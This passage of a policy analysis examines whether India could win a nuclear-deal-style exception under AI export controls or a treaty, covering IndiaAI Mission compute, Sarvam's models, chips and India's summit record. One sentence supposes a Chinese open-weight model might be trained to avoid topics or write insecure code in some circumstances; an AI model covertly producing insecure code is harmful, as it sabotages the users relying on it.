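| Nuclear deal | Possible AI equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian reactors, separate from military ones | Commercial and university data centres, separate from defence ones | The armed forces can copy a model trained in a civilian centre |
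| IAEA safeguards | A register of chips and checks on large training runs | Missing plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but a copied model doesn't |
| Imported uranium | Imported chips and access to models on foreign servers | Far fewer countries can supply them |
| Strategic fuel reserve | Spare chips, or model weights held in India | Chips fall behind in a few years and models in months |
| Promise not to pass on enrichment technology | Promise not to re-export chips or leak weights | Weights are much easier to smuggle |
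| Moratorium on nuclear tests | Voluntary limit on the size of training runs | India had tested weapons but has not trained a frontier model |
| Waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers Group | US licence exemption | One government can grant it quickly and withdraw it quickly |

Nuclear fuel supply is the most useful comparison. An Indian reactor can run for years on a stockpile, and the government told Parliament it was building one for its safeguarded reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A parliamentary committee still worries about the "strategic sensitivity of relying on imported fuel lines", World Nuclear News reports in *Indian parliamentarians stress urgency for uranium projects*. A bank using a model on an American server has no stockpile. The closest equivalent would be a copy of the model's weights in India, which Washington would probably resist, as it resisted selling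 enrichment technology.

India could also turn to several other countries for uranium. In 2009, Russia agreed to keep supplying fuel if its nuclear agreement with India ended. For frontier models, however, the main alternative to American companies is China, and India would be reluctant to give Beijing the same hold over its economy.

Separating civilian from military facilities would work less well in AI. The nuclear deal could leave eight reactors outside safeguards without defeating its purpose, because everyone already knew that India made weapons. But a single uninspected defence data centre could undo an AI treaty by training models above the MIRI draft's ceiling. An Indian exception makes sense under export controls, where Washington chooses who can buy, but not much under a treaty meant to stop everyone from building superintelligence. Under such a treaty, India would do better to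 bargain for a seat on the council.

India was also in a stronger bargaining position in 2005 than it is now. It already had the nuclear weapons that the rules were supposed to deny it, and Washington had given up hope of removing them. Today India has no frontier model for others to accommodate, but it can offer engineers, a huge market and sites for data centres. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven*, from October 2026, argues that India's data-centre boom has made it central to US AI export strategy "despite its non-aligned mantra". These assets matter to American companies, but Washington can do without them more easily than it could ignore India's nuclear weapons.

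The nuclear deal took almost three and a half years from the joint statement to its entry into force. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training run would become more than 200 times bigger over a negotiation that long. An exception defined by a fixed number of chips or FLOP would be obsolete before India could use it.

### Strategic agency and closer ties

Nirupama Rao, India's foreign secretary from 2009 to 2011, makes the broadest Indian argument for bargaining. She thinks every country will depend on others for AI to some extent, so autonomy alone is an illusory goal. She wants India to seek "strategic agency", meaning enough influence to widen its own options and affect international standards, so that other countries must take its decisions into account. IANS's *India must build ‘strategic agency’ in AI, not just autonomy* (2026) summarises her plan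 as "managed interdependence". India would work with France, Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries on research and manufacturing, with Singapore on regulation, and with the Gulf states on capital and energy. It would also build enough expertise to replace imported systems when necessary.

Rao is therefore arguing for many bargains, of which one with Washington might be the largest. Her plan fits India's nuclear experience, since India gained most from the waiver by using it to trade with several suppliers. It's harder to carry out in AI, because the partners she names can help with research, energy and money but have no equivalents of their own to the leading American models. She also knows how slowly India can deliver its side of a deal. As foreign secretary in July 2011, she said India would ratify the nuclear liability convention by the end of the year, but it didn't do so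 until 2016.

Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India makes a more direct case for American technology. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026), written in March, welcomed the declaration as a reversal of the Diffusion Framework. Bhandari thinks India must do more to earn its place as a trusted partner, because it is still modest in nearly every part of the AI supply chain, from chips to networking. In return, he wants assurances that Washington won't arbitrarily withdraw technology India has adopted. The shutdown of Fable 5 three months later showed why such assurances matter. Bhandari also expects India to keep hedging, and says that if it ever excluded Chinese companies from its AI supply chain, it would do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment.

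Others stress the chance to influence rules that are still being written. India's World's *India Joins Pax Silica* argues that membership gives India a say in standards for AI and trusted infrastructure. It calls India the group's first developing country and first member that is not an American treaty ally. The second claim is doubtful, since Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined earlier and have no defence treaty with the United States either. But India is plainly an unusual member, which may give it some bargaining power.

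The government has acted much as these writers recommend, though it hasn't said it is seeking a nuclear-style exception. In November 2026, five months after the shutdown, India joined the San Francisco Declaration, another US-led text. The declaration covers semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that nine other countries are part of it.

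American officials have been encouraging. In September, they called India an "extraordinary opportunity" for AI cooperation (INDIA New England News, *US Calls India an ‘Extraordinary Opportunity’ for AI Cooperation*, 2026). At a meeting in Houston the same month, the two countries' energy ministers discussed nuclear power and electricity for AI (Business Standard, *Power minister discusses nuclear roadmap, AI power infrastructure with US*, 2026).

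### Objections to an exception

An exception lasts only as long as the government that granted it wants it to. Bush spent a great deal of political capital on India, and even his deal shrank within three years. A deal with the Trump administration could be less secure, because the two governments have struggled with more ordinary business. Atlantic Council's *What it will take for the US and India to conclude a* (2026) describes how disputes over tariffs and market access repeatedly derailed a trade agreement when it seemed close. No single official could quickly cancel the nuclear deal, because it was backed by an act of Congress and a decision by 45 governments, but India's June assurance on AI has no such protection.

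Critics also fear that India would have to align itself with the countries that grant it an exception. When Congress debated the Hyde Act, the Senate wanted the president to certify that India was "fully and actively participating" in efforts to contain Iran's nuclear programme. Congress reduced this to a reporting requirement, but Indian opponents of the deal could see what the United States was coming to expect. India's World warns that the Pax Silica countries could adopt export controls that constrain India's ties with countries outside the group, and that India could end up with lower-end work such as packaging chips.

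The nuclear waiver constrained India less than the critics suggest. India kept buying reactors from Russia and gained access to more suppliers than before. An AI exception would probably constrain India more, because the United States controls more of the supply and wants to keep Chinese technology out.

The last objection comes from countries that did not get an exception. In The Diplomatic Insight's *India and the Quiet Erosion of Non-Proliferation Order*, a researcher at a Pakistani think tank asks why the suppliers made an exception for India but not for other countries outside the treaty. She concludes that a country's rank in the nuclear order now depends on its value to the great powers as well as its treaty status. Pakistan has an obvious interest in saying so, but the problem is real. In 2010, China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan without asking the suppliers for a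 waiver. It claimed that an older agreement covered them, but this was disputed.

If India won special access to chips or models, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Indonesia could ask for the same, and China could offer similar access to its partners. Washington would have to either widen the exception until the tiers meant little or explain why only India deserved it. India would also have to justify the exception to the developing countries whose support it would need in a campaign for equal limits.

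## Whether India could build frontier AI, and whether it needs to

What India would lose in a lower tier depends on what it could otherwise build. It almost certainly can't train a frontier model in the next few years without foreign chips, and probably couldn't even with them, so a limit on frontier training would mostly take away a future option. Unreliable access to other countries' models could hurt it much sooner. Indians who accept both points still disagree about whether the country should build its own models or focus on using foreign ones.

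### The IndiaAI Mission's money and chips

The Union Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion at the 2026 exchange rate) and a target of at least 10,000 GPUs, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the Mission spent only 192 million rupees in the year to March 2025. The government then cut the next year's budget from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion, and allotted 10 billion for the year after that. Even if the Mission spends both years' allocations in full, it will have used less than a fifth of its total budget in three of its five years.

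Private companies, including Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta, own the Mission's GPUs and bid to supply computing time, which the government subsidises for the start-ups, researchers and public bodies it approves. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the Mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs and that users paid about 65 rupees (68 US cents) an hour for each, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). It's less clear how many of them work. By June 2025, companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs in the first two rounds, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. No newer count has come to light.

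By August 2026, the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models and sanctioned 9.318 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The figure for hours looks too low. Sarvam's allotment of 4,096 H100s would use up that many hours in 95 days. The Mission's committed subsidies, about 12.75 billion rupees, would also come to nearly 1,370 rupees an hour, although companies had bid to supply H100s for around 140 rupees an hour. The figure may be missing a zero, because ten times as many hours would bring the subsidy down to 137 rupees an hour.

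Most of the subsidy goes to a few companies. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite a count by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October 2026. Builders of foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) received 83 percent of the money. Researchers, students and fellows received 0.8 percent, and some researchers got only 18 rupees. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan want India to support many more kinds of AI business. In Akshita Singh's *India's AI compute race* (2026), Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY says the government should concentrate its GPUs on a few deserving players, because scale matters so much for frontier models. He is right about scale, but the whole Mission is too small for a frontier programme, however the government divides it.

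India's GPU suppliers have spare capacity. A senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government therefore plans to let suppliers sell computing time to customers worldwide. It will also buy five years of computing time in advance in its latest bidding round, which is for 10,000 more GPUs.

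Some users nevertheless complain of shortages. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Akshita Singh that many of the available GPUs are better for running models than for training large ones. A consultant she interviewed objected to a seven-day limit on leases for fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model). Adding GPUs wouldn't help these users if the new ones were also poorly suited to their work or leased on the same terms.

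No approved successor to the Mission is known. In September, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that K. B. S. Sidhu, a former civil servant, had demanded that Punjab get its share of a National Frontier AI and Compute Fund worth 200 billion rupees (about $2.1 billion). Such a fund would be nearly twice as large as the Mission.

### One American laboratory's computing power

Anthropic has far more computing power at its Indiana site alone, the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. If every one of the Mission's GPUs were running and matched an H100, the Mission would have about a twentieth of that:

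38,231 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 5.5 percent

This comparison is rough because the Mission's GPUs vary widely. The first bidding round brought in 18,693, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 of the faster H200s. The chips are also split among 14 companies with data centres in six cities, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. India couldn't simply combine them for a large training run, which needs chips that can exchange data very quickly.

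The gap in money is even wider. At the Mission's price of about 140 rupees an hour for an H100, renting 700,000 of them for a year would cost:

700,000 × 8,760 hours × 140 rupees ≈ 858 billion rupees

That is about $9 billion a year, more than eight times the Mission's entire five-year budget, and Anthropic also uses computing power elsewhere.

A single frontier training run is less out of reach. A run the size of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra would take about 690 million H100 hours, with the chips running at 40 percent of full speed. At the Mission's price, it would cost 97 billion rupees, or just over $1 billion, which the Indian government could fund if it chose to. But the Mission's whole stock of GPUs would need about two years to finish the run, and if frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the leaders' runs would be 25 times as large by then.

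The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A lab that could afford only one attempt would have to get nearly everything right without those experiments.

Private investors have not made up the difference. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) puts the American total at about 50 times India's. Sarvam raised $346 million in 2026, 87 percent of the funding for start-ups building AI for Indian languages, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). Sarvam's $346 million would pay for about a third of one frontier training run.

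### The best Indian models

The government received more than 500 proposals for Indian models and picked 12 teams in the first two phases, according to a note from PIB, the government's press office. Among them, Gnani AI makes speech models and Avataar AI makes a video generator. BharatGen, a group led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, launched a multilingual model with 17 billion parameters in February 2026. Sarvam-105B, with 105 billion parameters, is the closest India has to a frontier model.

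Dhruvaraj (2026) notes in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* that Sarvam trains its models from scratch in India. Its earlier Sarvam-M, released in 2025, was adapted from a model by the French company Mistral. The change matters because a team that trains from scratch has to collect and clean trillions of words, keep thousands of chips working together and find out why a training run has gone wrong. India now has at least one team that can do this on a moderate scale.

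According to Construction World, the Mission's backers say that Indian models beat frontier models on some regional benchmarks, especially in understanding documents. This is plausible, since a smaller model can do better on Hindi or Tamil forms if its developers have better examples of them. But success on these benchmarks is weak evidence of ability in coding, mathematics or scientific research, where the leading laboratories mainly compete.

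The size of Sarvam's training run gives a better idea of how far behind it is. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about four times as much computation to train. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run of Sarvam's size could have matched DeepSeek-V3 by about March 2026. Sarvam launched its model in February 2026 and compared it with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. The company therefore seems to have been a little over a year behind a leading Chinese laboratory, which was itself behind the Americans.

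Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model should narrow the gap. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that the company intends it for coding, cybersecurity and work on biological molecules, which it says small models can't handle. These uses are much more ambitious than translation and government forms. But the model would probably still take less than a hundredth of the computation estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

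In June 2026, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the Indian government was set to acquire a small stake in the company through convertible instruments, in return for subsidised computing time. A stake of that size wouldn't let ministers decide what Sarvam builds or whose models it sells.

### Workers and researchers

The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that NASSCOM, the software industry's trade body, estimated India had 600,000 to 650,000 AI professionals in 2022 and would have more than 1.25 million by 2027. The wider IT industry employs 6 million, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). A frontier laboratory needs only a few thousand people, so the size of the workforce doesn't hold India back. These workers mostly install, adapt and maintain systems. That experience is valuable for a country that wants to use AI widely, but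 it doesn't teach anyone to design a frontier training run.

Open-source contributions are a slightly better measure of technical skill. In 2025, the government told Parliament that India ranked first on GitHub, where programmers share code, with 24 percent of all projects. In an August 2026 reply, it called India the second-largest contributor to AI projects there. The two rankings may measure different things, and both count a student's exercise the same as software that thousands of companies use.

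India looks much weaker in top research. MacroPolo, a former American think tank, studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those it ranked in the top fifth in 2022, about 5 percent had earned their first degree in India, compared with 47 percent in China. Only about one in five Indian researchers stayed to work in India, up from almost none in 2019. The data are four years old, and more may be returning from abroad now.

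Emigrants can come back with experience they couldn't have gained at home. Sarvam's founders, Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, earned their doctorates in the United States and Switzerland. But a frontier laboratory in India would need hundreds of such people, and it would have to compete for them with American companies that pay far more and have far more chips for experiments.

The Mission has put most of its effort into training the general public. More than 2.65 million people have completed its introductory course, while 686 students have received fellowships. Subbarao thinks that India lacks researchers who work on new model designs, how to select training data and how models work internally, and that courses for the general public won't produce them.

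### Who controls the data centres

American companies are building data centres in India on a scale the Mission can't approach. In late 2025, Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in the country, and Amazon $35 billion across all its Indian businesses. The Takshashila Institution expects the tax cuts for data centres in the February 2026 budget to raise demand more than the Mission's subsidies will.

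A Google data centre in India is subject to Indian law, so the government can tax it, demand data from it or cut off its electricity. But Google decides what runs on its chips, and US law applies to Google wherever it operates. India could seize the building in an emergency, but it would lose technical support, spare parts and future chips. These data centres give India jobs, faster service and something to bargain with, but little computing power that it could use against the US government's wishes.

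Another arrangement gives India more say. In February 2026, the Emirati state company G42 agreed to set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer (8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in India. According to Joshi, the money is Emirati and the chips come from the American company Cerebras, but India's rules govern the machine and require the data to stay in the country. The Indian government has also ordered its own machine, with about 1.1 exaflops, for a data centre in Delhi. The table converts both to H100s on the assumption that their makers count operations in the same way.

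| Computing power | Rough size in H100s | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | Up to 38,000, with 10,000 more planned | Indian companies own it and the government buys time on it |
| Emirati-funded supercomputer | 8,000 | G42 pays for it and Indian rules govern it |
| Government machine in Delhi | 1,100 | The Indian government |
| Anthropic's data centre in Indiana | 700,000 | Amazon owns it, under US law |

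Indian conglomerates may change these proportions. At the AI summit in February 2026, Reliance promised to invest $110 billion in AI and data infrastructure over seven years, and the Adani group promised $100 billion for data centres by 2035. If either keeps its promise, Indian companies could own enough computing power for a frontier laboratory. But they would still have to import the chips, and would probably rent much of the capacity to the American companies that can pay most for it.

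### What the chip programme can make

In July 2026, the Cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees for the second phase of India's semiconductor programme (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026). That is about $13.3 billion (Stan, *India pledges $20 billion to boost chips and smartphones*, 2026), or 12 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. For comparison, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's leading chips, spent about $41 billion on plant and equipment in 2025 alone.

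India approved 12 projects in the first phase. The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026) lists one ordinary chip factory, two factories for compound semiconductors (used in power equipment and radios, among other things) and nine plants that package chips. Three of the 12 had started commercial production by August. The ordinary factory, which Tata is building in Gujarat with a Taiwanese partner, will make chips on processes of 28 nanometres and older. TSMC was producing 28-nanometre chips in volume in 2011. Such chips are still useful in cars and appliances, but the H100 needs a process several generations newer and specialised memory that India doesn't make.

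IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026) reports that the government wants domestic production to meet 75 percent of India's chip demand by 2030. India could probably reach that target without making any competitive AI chips, since most chips a country uses are simpler.

Krishnan of MeitY also wants an Indian GPU within two years, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports that the plan was still unfinished in November. Designing a GPU in that time is plausible, since Indian engineers already design chips for foreign companies and the programme has helped Indian firms send 23 finished designs to factories. But a foreign factory would have to make any GPU good enough for frontier training,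 and developers would need software to replace the tools Nvidia has built over nearly 20 years. An Indian design would give India a little more bargaining power with Nvidia but leave it exposed to export controls on the factory.

### The argument for using AI

Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, is the best-known advocate of putting AI use first. In 2024, he said India shouldn't aim to build another large language model. He wanted to leave that to Silicon Valley's rich companies and have Indians use the results to build small models and useful services. Business Standard reports that he also believes voice is the only practical way to give all Indians equal access to digital services. Voice is especially important in India because the country has 22 official languages and hundreds of millions of basic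 mobile phones.

India's experience with Aadhaar supports him. India gained a great deal by giving more than a billion people a cheap way to prove who they are, using fingerprint scanners and databases it didn't invent. If AI brings similar benefits to farming, medicine and schools, most of the gain will go to the countries that use it well, whoever trained the models.

Officials favour this approach in speeches, such as Vaishnaw's on AI applications. The Takshashila Institution found that all 11 mentions of AI in the February 2026 budget speech were about its uses. The finance ministry's Economic Survey, published a few days earlier, also favoured smaller, practical models over a race for the largest ones. But more than four-fifths of the Mission's computing subsidies go to companies that build models.

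Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, would spend the mission's money on data rather than computing power. He argues that governments should subsidise only what the market won't provide. Computing power gets cheaper every year without India's help, and a GPU becomes outdated within a few years. Good data in India's languages won't be produced without subsidy, and it keeps its value when the next model arrives. Subbarao similarly warns that even 50,000 H100s would be useless without enough text in Indian languages.

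Sahdev's argument holds for models a step or two behind the frontier, which get cheaper every year. But frontier models keep getting more expensive because developers spend more than the savings on larger training runs. Falling prices also don't help a country whose supplier refuses to sell.

Nilekani's view depends even more on secure access. He stated it when Indians could take access to American models for granted, before the June 2026 cutoff showed that Washington could withdraw a model within hours. If India had a reliable guarantee of access, it would lose little for some years by not building frontier models. Without that guarantee, Indian companies could build their services on a model and then lose access to it for reasons unrelated to them.

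### Raghavan's digital colony

Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam thinks relying on foreign models is dangerous even if India never loses access to them. In a speech in Bengaluru in November 2026, he said India risked becoming a "digital colony". Indians send their questions to foreign systems, and foreign companies use the data to improve those systems, which then attract more Indians. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, and compared this to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth.

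The comparison is only partly fair. A bale of cotton can be sold only once, but Indians who send ChatGPT a question keep their information and get an answer. Many business contracts also forbid suppliers from training on customers' data. Raghavan has a stronger case about skills and profits. If Indian engineers only connect foreign models to Indian customers, they won't learn how to build models, and the highest profits will go abroad. He has a commercial interest in this argument, since his company sells the alternative.

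That same week, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs models from several developers on computers in India. Its catalogue includes Sarvam's own model and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). Critics asked why a company that had received public money to build Indian models was selling Chinese ones. The government replied that Sarvam had not misused the Mission's support, and the company said it ran the service on GPUs bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

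The service fits Raghavan's argument better than the critics allow, though they have a point about symbolism. When a Chinese model runs on Sarvam's machines, users' questions stay in India and nobody in Beijing can switch the model off. By that test, a downloaded DeepSeek model is more sovereign than an American one on a server in Virginia. But DeepSeek may have trained its model to avoid certain subjects or to write insecure code in some circumstances, and the buyer has no right to the next version.

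### Managing dependence

Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, argues for managing dependence instead of trying to end it. Joshi supports a similar approach, treating sovereignty as a matter of degree. A country might have its own data and applications, share ownership of its data centres and buy its chips from abroad. Nearly every government is in this position to some extent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank cited by Joshi, found that Nvidia alone supplied the GPUs for 52 percent of the AI infrastructure projects it tracked worldwide.

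India could decide which interruptions to AI services it can't tolerate and prepare for those. A bank that uses Claude to answer customers could test every few months whether it can switch to an open-weight model on Indian servers, and how much worse the service becomes. A hospital might need a working substitute within an hour, while a film studio could wait a month. The government could require such tests for essential services, as financial regulators already require banks to prepare for computer failures. These preparations would cost far less than a frontier laboratory and protect more people from a sudden cutoff.

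Hosting models in India wouldn't remove every risk, because an insecure Indian host could do an Indian bank as much damage as an unreliable American one. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminals now sell prompts and answers stolen from companies that host AI models, at around $1,000 per terabyte. Some of this data includes passwords and details of banks' internal networks. They complain that India has neither a mature security standard for these hosts nor enough companies that can check them.

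This approach fits India's situation well, but it doesn't help much with the most capable models. If Washington let only vetted partners use the fastest model at finding software flaws, an Indian hospital could switch to a weaker model, but Indian cyber defenders would have no equivalent. India would then need either guaranteed access or a frontier model of its own.

### Market size as leverage

India's 1.4 billion people give it another form of protection. Raghavan complained that Indians are proud to be the largest users of ChatGPT, because he considers that usage a sign of dependence. Others think it gives India leverage, because AI companies depend on India too. OpenAI offered Indians a year's free subscription in late 2025, and Google gave free subscriptions to millions of Jio's customers. Both companies evidently expect these users to be worth a great deal later. The data centres they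 are building in India would also be hard to move.

India has closed its market before, when it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly border clash with China. India was TikTok's largest foreign market, and Indians quickly moved to American substitutes. The ban showed that India would accept some inconvenience to make a point, but it had no visible effect on China's behaviour at the border.

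India has some leverage over American companies, but it is indirect. Anthropic objected to the June order and still had to obey it, because the Commerce Department controlled access. India can threaten a company's future revenue and hope that the company lobbies Washington. That might work in a dispute over taxes or chip sales, but it is less likely to work when officials believe that a model endangers national security. Free users bring in little money today, so the threat will become stronger only as Indians start to pay.

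A threat to exclude American models is credible only if India has a substitute, and the best substitutes are currently Chinese. Token Factory therefore strengthens India's bargaining position, even if it embarrasses Sarvam. American negotiators have more reason to offer reliable access if they know Indian companies can switch to DeepSeek within days. For the same reason, Washington may ask India to stop using Chinese models in exchange for that access, and India should be slow to agree.

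### India's routes to the frontier

Using only Indian chips, India has almost no chance of reaching the frontier before the mid-2030s, because nothing in its chip programme would produce competitive AI processors by then. A determined government working with one of the big conglomerates could probably use imported chips to train a model of today's frontier size within two or three years. By then the frontier would have advanced, and keeping up would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. India could raise that much for a war, but no minister has proposed spending it on AI.

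Partners would help, but the available ones are too small or too closely tied to the United States. The Emirati supercomputer, the largest joint project so far, has about 1 percent of the computing power of Anthropic's Indiana site. France has a serious AI company in Mistral, and the Gulf states have money and energy. A group that pooled these resources might build a good model a year or so behind the leaders. The group would still depend on American chips, and its members would have to agree on who owned the weights. A partnership with an American laboratory could bring frontier AI to India sooner, but under American control.

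Building on open-weight models is much more promising. The best of them are some months behind the frontier, and adapting them is cheap. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so training it on another trillion tokens of Indian text would take:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Sarvam's 4,096 H100s could do this in less than two days. India could repeat the process with each new release and stay within about a year of the frontier in its own languages, for a tiny fraction of what the leaders spend. Its progress would depend on foreign companies, mostly Chinese, continuing to publish their weights, though no one could withdraw a model India had already downloaded.

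A frontier limit alone would therefore do India little harm, because India could still adapt existing models. A low limit that also covered adaptation would harm it more. The MIRI draft would limit further training to 10²³ FLOP, less than half of what the DeepSeek example would need.

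## What India has signed and declined at summits, in BRICS and at the UN

India has signed nearly every broad, non-binding text on civilian AI that other governments have offered it, but has not joined several on military AI. None of the texts it signed would have stopped an Indian company from training a model, so its record doesn't show whether it would accept such a limit. The record does show which dangers India is willing to name, and how much it will leave out of a text to keep the support of both the United States and China.

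### From Bletchley to Paris

The British government held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. India signed the resulting declaration alongside the United States and China. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. India has signed no clearer statement about frontier risk, though this one required little beyond further cooperation.

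India went slightly further in Seoul in May 2024. It joined the ministers' statement, which China didn't join, but not the leaders' declaration signed by ten countries and the European Union. The ministers agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took steps to reduce them. Their examples included models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

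France and India co-chaired that summit in Paris in February 2025, and it produced no thresholds. Its statement was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. India and China signed it, while the United States and Britain refused. The US vice president, J. D. Vance, had complained there of "hand-wringing about safety", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

India doesn't deserve most of the blame for the missing thresholds. France was the host, and the meetings had grown from 27 participating countries at Bletchley to more than a hundred in Paris, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. But India is not known to have publicly objected to dropping the thresholds.

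### What the New Delhi Declaration commits anyone to

India had much more control over the next summit, which it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. It chaired all seven working groups, each with foreign co-chairs. Each group covered one of the summit's pillars, which the organisers called *chakras*. The final text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), links each pillar to at least one voluntary project.

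| Pillar | What the summit produced | How the signatories treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "Take note" of it as voluntary and non-binding |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of use cases to copy | "Take note" of it as voluntary |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a store of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note | "Recognize the development" of it as voluntary and non-binding |
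| Science | A network of institutions using AI in science | "Take note" of it as voluntary |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons | "Take note" of its development as voluntary |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | "Take note" of them, the principles as voluntary |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles and a playbook on efficient AI | Recognise that the voluntary principles "would guide" them, and "take note" of the playbook |

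At the UN, "taking note" of something means neither approving nor disapproving of it. Diplomats tend to use the phrase the same way in other meetings, so the signatories probably only acknowledged that most of these projects existed, without adopting them even as voluntary ones.

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in roughly 900 words, and "non-binding" three times. One of the few things the signatories say they will do is work to foster a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity, and they qualify even this with "while respecting national sovereignty". Indian, American or Chinese diplomats could quote that phrase as grounds for refusing the inspectors proposed in the MIRI draft.

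The ministry lists 90 countries as endorsers, plus the European Union and IFAD, the UN's agricultural development fund. Early press reports gave slightly lower numbers. Russia and Ukraine are both on the list, as are Iran and Israel. Four of the five countries Waslekar wanted in the core group for his equal-limits agreement endorsed the text, and South Africa did not.

### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

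The Charter comes closest to India's complaint about tiers. Its stated aims are to promote access to basic AI resources, support innovation suited to local needs and strengthen resilient AI ecosystems. Kavita Bhatia, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, and Anurag Deb argued in an op-ed that the summit had shifted attention from concentrated resources to "democratic diffusion", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*.

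A companion platform, MAITRI, is supposed to connect governments and researchers with the building blocks of AI so that countries don't each have to start from nothing. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the working group, told the Carnegie Endowment that the group had drawn on India's experience with the Aadhaar identity system, the UPI payment system and the IndiaAI Mission.

That experience is a good guide to sharing software, which another country can copy for almost nothing, but not to sharing compute, because an Indian company can't use a chip that India has lent to Kenya. The Charter could therefore spread datasets, tools and training courses quite widely without changing who can build a frontier model.

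The signatories of the summit declaration only take note of the Charter, which they describe as a framework for promoting access "while respecting national laws". This is weaker than Carnegie's description of the Charter as a collective commitment that the summit adopted in its declaration. National laws include US export controls, so when Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two best models less than four months later, its own summit's text on access gave India no grounds to object.

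### What it leaves out about frontier risk

The working group on AI risks was called "safe and trusted AI", but the declaration uses the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" don't appear in the text. No public account explains who wanted the change, though the United States had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

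In the passage on security, which is about a hundred words long, the signatories consider it important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects" and recognise the value of technical solutions, voluntary industry-led measures, and policies that allow innovation. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, read this as a cautious reference to dangers such as misinformation, surveillance and new pathogens, none of which the text mentions.

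Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, presented the International AI Safety Report to delegates in New Delhi. According to Brookings, the report covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which India and other countries had agreed in Seoul to work on. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said people in the corridors had discussed risks including loss of control more urgently than ever, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

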